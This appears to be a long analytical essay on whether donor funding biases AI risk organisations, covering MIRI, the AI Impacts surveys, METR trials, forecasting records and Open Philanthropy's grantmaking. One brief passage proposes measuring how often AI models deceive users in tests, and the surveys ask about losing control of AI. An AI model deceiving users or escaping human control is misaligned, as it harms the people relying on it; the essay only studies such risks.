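A reassurance from the organisation inclined to warn should change the estimate much more than a warning from it. The organisation would say that the risk is low in 5 of the 100 high-risk cases and 180 of the 900 low-risk ones, so the estimated chance of high risk should fall from 10% to 5 ÷ 185, or 2.7%. Its warning multiplies the odds of high risk by 1.19 and its reassurance divides them by 4, so it would take about eight independent warnings from such organisations to cancel one reassurance.

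If an AI risk organisation reports that a feared behaviour didn't appear, its income gives it no reason to invent that result, so outsiders can trust this finding against interest more than they can trust the organisation's warnings. But reassurance from the more selective organisation lowers the estimate even further, to 0.8%. Reassurance from the organisation inclined to warn would lower it more than that only if the organisation's bias also made it very unlikely to miss a real danger. For example, if it failed to warn in just 1% of high-risk cases, its reassurance would lower the estimate to about 0.6%.

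If an organisation would warn whatever the facts were, its warning isn't evidence of danger or of safety, so the estimate should stay at 10%. Andreessen's advice to process paid warnings "appropriately" is sound if it means giving them less weight, but it would be a mistake to treat the payment as a sign that AI is harmless.

The same calculation applies to the critics. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, replied to Andreessen that his optimism would also push up the value of AI companies. Suppose an investor in AI would offer reassurance with probability 0.95 if the risk were low and 0.80 if it were high. An outsider who put the chance of high risk at 10% should lower it only to about 8.6% after hearing the investor's reassurance.

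Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, give the usual reply to arguments about motives. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that whether a danger is profitable to discuss has no effect on whether it is real, and that people who want to know if it is real should examine the arguments about AI itself ("Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status").

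Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a motive can't refute an argument. But they were answering a charge against the heads of AI companies, and most readers can't judge the technical arguments for themselves. They also rely on testimony themselves, mentioning on the same page a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and hundreds of visibly nervous researchers. When a warning depends on who is giving it, it is fair to ask how readily that person would have given it even if it were false.

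The discount should be smaller when outsiders can check the work. If a group publishes its code, data and all its results, a sceptic can rerun the experiment, and the group's income hardly matters. If it offers only its overall judgement that the risk is high, outsiders have to rely much more on the probabilities in the table, which nobody has measured for real organisations. Critics who treat an organisation's warnings as worthless assume that it would warn almost as often if the risk were low, while defenders who see no need for a discount assume that it rarely would.

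### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI is a useful case because Weiss-Blatt used its co-founder as an example, and because it moved from research to public warning. Its income was roughly $1 million in 2015. Larger gifts followed, including $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in 2020. In May 2021 MIRI announced two cryptocurrency gifts worth about $20 million in total, one from Buterin.

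Between these gifts, MIRI gave donors bad news. In December 2020 it said that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress, and that it was looking for a new strategy. On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new aim was to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". MIRI's communications lead confirmed that, despite the date, the post gave his real views. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues take the post to mean that he put humanity's chance of survival at zero.

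In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an essay in Time magazine calling for governments to shut down all large AI training runs and to be willing to enforce this with air strikes on data centres. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, because it thought research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

The order of events counts against a simple version of the charge. MIRI received its largest gifts before it turned to public warning and didn't hold another public fundraiser until the end of 2025, so it had no urgent need for money when it changed course. Its message was also poorly suited to attracting donors who want to know what their money will achieve, since MIRI was saying that years of research had disappointed and that humanity would probably die anyway.

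The admission of failure went against MIRI's interest only by making MIRI look less able to solve the problem. It did not make the problem look any smaller. An outsider should therefore credit MIRI with candour about its own research, but should not give more weight to its claims that AI is dangerous. Admitting that some of the dangers it had described were less serious than it thought would have gone against its interest on that question.

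Critics can also compare MIRI with the March of Dimes, because when MIRI's original programme failed, it found other work instead of closing and returning its money. Since 2024 its main work has been to warn people, which is much closer than its earlier mathematical research to what Weiss-Blatt means by panic as a business. But an organisation that sincerely believed everyone was about to die would do the same, so MIRI's survival doesn't show which explanation is right.

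There is better evidence for Ng's version, in which people respond to attention. After the essay in Time, Yudkowsky gave many interviews. He told the magazine that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he "doubled down on that". Attention changed his behaviour, but it doesn't explain his pessimism, which he had published a year earlier, when he expected few people to listen.

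MIRI's audience grew again after the Hugging Face break-in. Soares told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. He then went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came into the room with questions, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. An outside event drew this attention after years of warnings had failed to, though Yudkowsky and Soares's book had already persuaded one member of Congress, Greg Casar.

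MIRI would almost certainly keep warning even if the risk were much lower than it believes, because its leaders formed their view long ago and have kept it as MIRI's income rose and its research failed. Another warning from MIRI should therefore hardly change an outsider's estimate of the risk. Funding has little to do with this, since a warning from a wealthy person who had held the same view for as long and never taken a donation should count for just as little.

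## Evidence on whether donor-funded work overstates the risk

An outsider could compare forecasts with events, check whether reassuring results were made public, and compare what groups with different funders concluded about the same question. If donor money encourages exaggeration, the donor-funded groups should have reached more alarming conclusions.

### Comparing results by funder

Studies are most often compared by funder in medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

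| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | No grade given |

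The risk ratio is the share of company-funded studies that report a given result, divided by the same share among other studies. With a ratio of 1.27, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would. The interval for harms is so wide that company funding could make favourable results on harms more or less common.

Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies were no different from the others in how they assigned patients to treatments or in selective reporting, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the bias. One clue, in the last row of the table, is that company-funded studies more often reached conclusions their own results didn't support.

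The pattern isn't universal. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal experiments on drugs for clogged arteries, found larger benefits in studies without company funding. But 18 of the 19 company-funded studies had conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether reviewers' conflicts of interest affected the results of their reviews.

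There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 1.27 to AI risk. A drug company earns more if its product does well in a trial, but a donor earns nothing when a researcher finds that an AI model is dangerous. The closest counterpart to a drug company is an AI company testing its own model, which would be biased towards finding the model safe. Medical trials are also easier to compare, because most have a declared funder and many use similar methods to answer the same question. AI risk research ranges from surveys to experiments on models to arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

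The finding about conclusions may apply better to AI risk research. A researcher can run a sound experiment on a model and then write a summary that claims more than the data support, and a donor who already fears AI might not object.

To measure whether donor-funded work overstates the risk, researchers would have to pick a question that many groups have studied, such as how often AI models deceive users in tests. They would collect every such test from a fixed period and record whether donors, AI companies, governments or universities paid for it. People who didn't know who funded each test would rate its data and conclusions separately. To find unpublished results, the researchers would also start from lists of grants and check whether each grant led to a publication.

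If 64% of donor-funded tests and 50% of other tests had alarming results, a comparison would need about 200 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a clear difference might not mean that donor-funded work overstates the risk, because donors may pay people to look where problems are most likely. Giving teams with different funders the same model and the same test would be more informative.

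### The AI Impacts surveys

The donor-funded work critics most often call slanted is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked AI researchers about the future of the technology. The group's funders have included Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

The 2023 edition is the largest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitations described the survey vaguely so that people wouldn't decide whether to answer based on their views about risk. Participants were offered $50 or an equivalent donation.

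They put one of three questions about catastrophe to each participant, chosen at random.

| Participants gave the probability of | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
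| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet people who read about losing control gave higher probabilities on average, by more than chance would usually produce. Mentioning a specific danger seems to have made it feel more likely.

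Grace and colleagues report even larger effects of wording. Participants gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance for every occupation until 2116. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but a figure such as 5% is clearly a rough guess.

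Press reports often made the survey result sound firmer than it was. Headlines in January 2024 mostly said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone could answer 10% while expecting humanity to survive.

Scientific American collected the main objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required participants to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist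 at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She also said that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction.

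Dietterich's objection points to a problem with the sample, because a sceptic who refuses to answer leaves a more worried group of participants. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about differences between groups, but within a group, people's views could still have affected whether they answered.

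AI Impacts published results that its critics could use. In its 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome had dropped from 14% to 9% in a year, and 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. If AI Impacts wanted only to frighten people, it would have had good reason to leave these questions out of the next survey or the paper.

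*Forecasting AI Progress*, a paper by another team, reports on a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. According to Grace and colleagues, the survey's median participant put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys were in different years and drew on different people, so the gap may have nothing to do with who paid for them.

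### The latest edition

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the share of participants who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. The median rose to 10% because that share passed one half, although most people's views may have changed little.

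The low response rate matters more here. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as everyone else to answer the survey, they would make up about 34% of the people invited, not the 51% found among respondents. If they were three times as likely to answer, they would still make up about 26%. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the previous edition, made a similar calculation and thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

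The rest of the survey doesn't suggest widespread panic in the profession. Portfolio reports that 34% of participants would feel most optimistic with faster AI progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed. Participants were more worried about false information, such as deepfakes, which 83% rated a substantial or extreme concern, than about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, which only 46% rated that way. However, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

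The timing also counts against the idea that AI Impacts depends on alarm. AI Impacts took 21 months to announce that the median had doubled, and in October 2025 Grace still said in its *FAQ* that the results were coming soon. An organisation that needed frightening headlines would have had a strong reason to announce the result sooner.

### Reassuring results that reached the public

METR, which relies on donations, published one of the best-known findings against fast AI progress. In July 2025 it reported a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected the tools to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

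Many scenarios of AI catastrophe begin with AI speeding up AI research, so the finding that AI slowed skilled programmers was inconvenient for people who consider those scenarios likely. The trial also made it harder to interpret the chart METR is known for, which shows AI abilities growing rapidly. But METR also stood to benefit from publishing the trial, because surprising results attract attention whichever side they support.

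The result didn't last. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI tools and that newly recruited ones took about 4% less, though neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Some developers had also become unwilling to do tasks without AI. METR thought this was probably hiding part of the benefit, and it decided to redesign the experiment. AI tools had improved a lot since the first trial, and METR explained why its new estimates were unreliable. Both facts weaken the possible criticism that METR had returned to a more alarming message.

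The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, also gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving. In a 2022 tournament, it asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 3% among AI experts, 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, and 0.38% among the 88 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, therefore helped pay for a figure that people can cite to argue that concern about AI is exaggerated.

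The institute's newer project is a panel of experts who answer questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their views with the public's. *Introducing LEAP* reports that, for 2030, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the institute had probably misreported the answers to this question, so these two figures may be unreliable.

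*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the institute's median expert expected human-level AI in 2050, if it arrived this century. Portfolio notes that this expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Most other groups would have given a donor more alarming forecasts.

A 2026 study by the research group Active Site also had a reassuring result on biological weapons. Researchers have worried that chatbots could teach amateurs the laboratory skills needed to make a dangerous virus. Active Site gave 153 novices harmless tasks that together resembled this work. It randomly assigned some to use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others to use only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it.

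That is only about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a combined estimate suggested AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence about newer models or people with some training.

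Published examples can't show how many reassuring results stayed unpublished. Registering studies in advance helps, because outsiders can notice when a promised result never appears. Active Site registered its trial before it began, and AI Impacts registered its 2023 survey and the analysis. If more AI risk organisations did the same for their experiments on models, it would be much easier to test the suspicion that they hide good news.

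### Forecasts against events

The AI Futures Project, which relies on donations, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, an AI company uses its own AI systems to speed up research until the systems far surpass people, and in one ending they kill everyone. The scenario gave dates and numbers, so readers could check its early part against events.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the less precise predictions were on schedule. So the group overstated the speed of progress in its scenario, and said so publicly. It also chose which predictions to grade and how, so an independent grader might have reached a different figure.

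Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

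AI Impacts' survey participants probably also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023 they thought it would take 22 years before AI had an even chance of proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. By September 2026, people were already using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The expected date for machines that outperform people at every task has moved from 2061 to 2042 over successive AI Impacts surveys.

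| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The pace of progress during 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2035 | 2025 |
| Experts in the same tournament | Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2030 | 2025 |

Donors paid for all three of these forecasts, and the errors went in both directions. That is hard to explain if the money mainly rewards alarm. A simpler explanation fits better, that the AI Futures Project chose a fast scenario because its staff expected fast progress, while the tournament recruited people with a wider range of views.

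The superforecasters' record also makes their 0.38% estimate less reassuring. They gave the lowest estimate of extinction risk and were the furthest off about the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly has an obvious reason to think it won't cause extinction this century. But people can underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe, so the superforecasters' error about AI progress doesn't show how much higher their extinction estimate should be.

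### Worried researchers with other employers

Donors' money doesn't seem to be the main source of concern about AI, because that concern isn't rare among people who are paid by someone else. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of recklessly racing to build systems they couldn't control.

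SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%.

The non-profit Palisade Research, which made these interviews, approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews don't show what most company researchers think. Company staff also have an incentive to overstate the risk, because making a product sound frightening can make it sound impressive. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company paid her.

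Company safety teams are also not fully separate from the donor-funded field. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic. His salary no longer depends on donors, but he could have taken both jobs because he was already worried about AI, the same selection effect that fills AI risk organisations with worried people.

Surveys of the wider profession avoid some of these problems. In a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues, who cite the survey, report that 64% disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population took part, about 5%.

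The news publication Cybernews ran a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. It found that 30% thought it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly half nevertheless expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. A news site also has reasons to like alarming answers, but not the ones critics attribute to donor-funded organisations. Similar levels of concern in surveys with different organisers make it less likely that donors' money produced the concern.

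The prominence of the concern seems to depend more on the survey method. Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, and only 3% named existential risk. A person can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. But a survey that asks directly about extinction will make the worry look more central to researchers' thinking than it is.

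### Attention to present harms

A related complaint is that discussing catastrophe takes money and attention from harms that AI already causes. Van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction served as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. The complaint could be true even if nobody had exaggerated the risk.

The most direct evidence comes from late 2023, after a spring in which two open letters and the release of GPT-4 had brought the idea of extinction into the news. It covers five areas:

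- **Policy.** In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk.
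- **Google searches.** Searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose. When interest in existential risk went up by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League went up by 0.3 and interest in copyright went down by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Social media.** Prominent critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and at least three of them saw a sudden jump.
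- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Climate change.** Concern about the distant effects of global warming doesn't seem to have stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution, though many of them had started on that problem first.

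None of this evidence is strong. The search figures depend on a simple model of why people look things up, which leaves out many influences. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August may reflect decisions made before the spring. The person who compiled the evidence worked in AI governance and was closer to the side that worries about existential risk. Nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the two letters.

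A sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, the worst version of the complaint, is unlikely because it would have shown up in the evidence. The evidence can't rule out a slower shift in the three years since, during which donors have put far more money into AI risk.

If that money would otherwise have gone to something else, it more likely would have gone to Moskovitz and Tuna's other causes, such as reducing lead poisoning. The Algorithmic Justice League has relied on other foundations, including Ford.

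## Dependence on the funder's opinions

Donors' money could make AI risk organisations agree with their funders, even if it doesn't make them more alarmist. An organisation with one main funder has a reason to say what that funder accepts, whether that is alarming or reassuring.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recognised this problem in 2017, in a footnote to its announcement of a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It wrote that a recipient that got much of its money from Open Philanthropy could become "dependent on us and accountable primarily to us". The funder would then have to either give advice that nobody else balanced or leave the recipient with almost no oversight. Ben Hoffman quoted the footnote in *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017), an essay criticising how much the movement trusted a few of its own people.

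### How it differs from the incentive charge

Suppose a funder puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and two researchers who depend on its grants privately put it at 2% and 50%. Both want to keep their grants, so each moves their public estimate halfway towards the funder's.

| Researcher's view of the funder | Private estimate | Public estimate if funding rewards alarm | Public estimate if funding rewards agreement |
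|---|---|---|---|
| Too worried | 2% | Above 2% | 6% |
| Too calm | 50% | Above 50% | 30% |

If funding rewards agreement with the funder, the two researchers' average estimate falls from 26% in private to 18% in public, and the gap between their estimates halves from 48 percentage points to 24. Dependence on this funder would therefore make them sound calmer overall. Someone could look for this narrowing by asking researchers the same question anonymously and under their own names. If funding instead rewarded alarm, both researchers would give higher estimates under their own names.

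### Beliefs about when AI will arrive

People in the field have claimed that its funding pushes opinion in both directions. Much of the argument is about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human abilities.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked readers to check his belief that Open Philanthropy (the largest funder) and much of effective altruism had expected AI too late and thought catastrophe too unlikely. He claimed these beliefs "were in control of funding". His example was a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for human-level AI about 30 years away. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected it to take longer.

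A funder can make a mistaken forecast without punishing people who disagree. Open Philanthropy made its large grant to MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, in 2020, when MIRI was far more worried than Cotra's estimate implied. Yudkowsky also disagreed openly, publishing a long rebuttal of Cotra's method that he later said he had expected to have almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. His complaint is some evidence that the funder was hard to persuade, but his own case is evidence against the idea that it funded only people who agreed with it.

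Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thought the pressure instead favoured predictions that powerful AI would arrive soon. In a 2019 essay she described these short timelines as a kind of scam, because people who predict them can attract money and influence, and can avoid scrutiny by calling their reasons too dangerous to publish. She was writing about AI companies and professors as well as the donor-funded field.

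The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. He also objected to the word "scam", which he thought confused lying with honest but biased reasoning. Another reader pointed out that most AI researchers expected progress to be slow and feared losing their funding if a wave of hype collapsed. A researcher she had quoted said she had taken his words slightly out of context, and she added a link to his correction.

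Taylor gave reasons to expect a bias towards short timelines, but she didn't show that anyone had shortened a forecast to get a grant. She also wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing, so her case rested partly on her own forecast. One commenter who had worried about hype in 2019 admitted six years later that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact.

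Taylor and Yudkowsky could both be right if they were describing different funders. A company selling AI may like to hear that the technology is close, while a cautious foundation may distrust anyone who says so. But their claims can't both hold for the whole field, because funding can't have made everyone's timelines both longer and shorter.

### The same people in several roles

Hoffman was concerned more with how the movement decided whom to trust than with any particular belief. GiveWell estimated in advance how much good a charity would do, but measured its own success mainly by website visits and the money donors gave on its advice. He compared this to a three-year-old filling her own reward chart with stickers.

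One of his examples was VillageReach, a charity that worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, but later found reasons to doubt this. GiveWell's total for money moved still included the more than $2 million that donors had sent to the charity.

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism launched four funds for people who wanted experts to choose where their donations went. All the managers worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy ran two of the funds. He was also a trustee of the centre, which one of his funds was allowed to support. An organisation that Open Philanthropy had turned down could therefore apply to one of his funds and be assessed by the same person.

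The centre replied that it respected these evaluators most, and that they knew which gaps Open Philanthropy would leave. Its marketing manager called the arrangement a first version and said the centre eventually aimed to have other managers too. This partly happened when the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four, later used evaluators from elsewhere, including a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

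Hoffman's testimony is strong evidence of who held which position, since anyone could check that, and he corrected the essay after a reader found unreliable information in it. His testimony is weaker evidence that the arrangement led to bad grants, because people with several roles can still choose well. In AI risk, though, nobody can yet measure whether the grants prevented a catastrophe, so an evaluator's reputation depends even more on what other evaluators think.

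Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint from experience. He said he had worked for years to give the field more sources of money, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this work and, he said, had several times discouraged him from doing it. He blamed Open Philanthropy for much of the field's dependence on a single grantmaker.

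Another participant in the discussion asked why Open Philanthropy should have paid to help Tallinn, an independent donor, give away his own money. Habryka answered that he had wanted help only with running costs, so that Lightspeed could attract more donors. He conceded that leaving this to Tallinn wasn't a crazy decision. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded Habryka, and that he too wanted more funders in the field.

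Habryka had lost funding and was building a rival way to give grants, so he had reasons to describe Open Philanthropy harshly. Moskovitz's reply makes the story more credible, but Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's account of the conversations. Habryka said he had picked up most of the discouragement in casual talk with staff, and a casual remark from a funder's staff can sound like an instruction to someone who needs the funding.

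### The sub-causes that Good Ventures left

In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it would leave several sub-causes that Open Philanthropy had recommended to it. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation also no longer planned to enter new causes. It said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and was no reflection on the value of the recipients' work. Its leaders felt overstretched and wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more.

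Habryka estimated that Good Ventures made about $600 million a year in grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. Five percent of that would be $30 million, which was a small amount for the foundation but a large one for some recipients.

Good Ventures didn't list the sub-causes in its announcement. Open Philanthropy mentioned only one new area it had hoped to explore, the possible moral status of "digital minds" (AI systems that might be able to suffer), so other people had to work out the rest.

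| Area | What people in the field reported |
|---|---|
| Invertebrates and wild animals | Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost the funder behind much of its work on them |
| Digital minds | Rethink Priorities believed it had also lost significant funding here |
| The rationality community | Habryka said Lightcone had lost its funding, and Todd also listed MIRI |
| Outreach to secondary-school pupils | Todd named Non-trivial, which had a $1 million funding gap |
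| Republican-leaning think tanks | Todd named the Foundation for American Innovation |

These reports aren't equally reliable. Rethink Priorities knew who had paid for its work on animals, but one of its staff members called the estimate about digital minds speculative. Todd used his own categories to describe what he had seen while working as an evaluator for another fund.

When asked about the decision, Moskovitz said he generally thought the abandoned work was valuable, but that grants took up his time, energy and political influence as well as his money. He worried, for example, that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He had also learned that people would hold him responsible for whatever a recipient did later. Many San Francisco residents associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney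 he hadn't voted for, because he had once given money for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin.

Habryka objected that a community trying to control AI systems should ask whether those systems matter morally. He also argued that unusual research had attracted Tallinn and other independent donors to the field, so dropping it could make the field more dependent on Good Ventures in the long run. Moskovitz doubted that his earlier grants had brought in such donors.

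Good Ventures kept funding work on AI catastrophe while it dropped other areas, including research on shrimp and insects, which has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Its leaders seem to have refused topics mainly because they didn't want to spend time on them or defend them. Neither a financial incentive to keep up alarm about AI nor a simple preference for people who agree with the funder explains these withdrawals well.

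In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some research on the long-term future, case by case. The announcement did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community. Berger didn't think the change was huge, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors who could pay for such projects.

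### The dispute over right-of-centre policy work

Before that change, Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided policy work that was even slightly right of centre. A senior figure in the movement replied only that this was false. Habryka complained that the reply gave no evidence, and asked a language model to search Open Philanthropy's list of 2024 grants for right-leaning American political organisations. It found none. But its political classifications were unreliable, because when he also asked about left-leaning organisations, at someone else's suggestion, it included some global health and animal welfare groups.

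Others pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants to the Niskanen Center, which has libertarian roots, for work on immigration. Open Philanthropy also supported a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union in 2021. These grants show that it did not generally refuse to fund the right, but they don't show which AI grants Good Ventures would accept after 2024.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI policy team, then gave a more precise answer. Good Ventures had told his team that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as "somewhat fuzzy" but far narrower than Habryka had claimed. He said Good Ventures still supported many organisations that worked with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship programme, and that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. Millions of dollars were available,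 perhaps tens of millions, but after years of searching his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend.

Habryka thought this made the change sound too small. He estimated that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, and offered to bet that the share was above 90%. Muehlhauser said 95% was wrong, particularly for his own team. Habryka conceded that the share for AI policy could be much lower, but didn't withdraw his estimate for Open Philanthropy as a whole.

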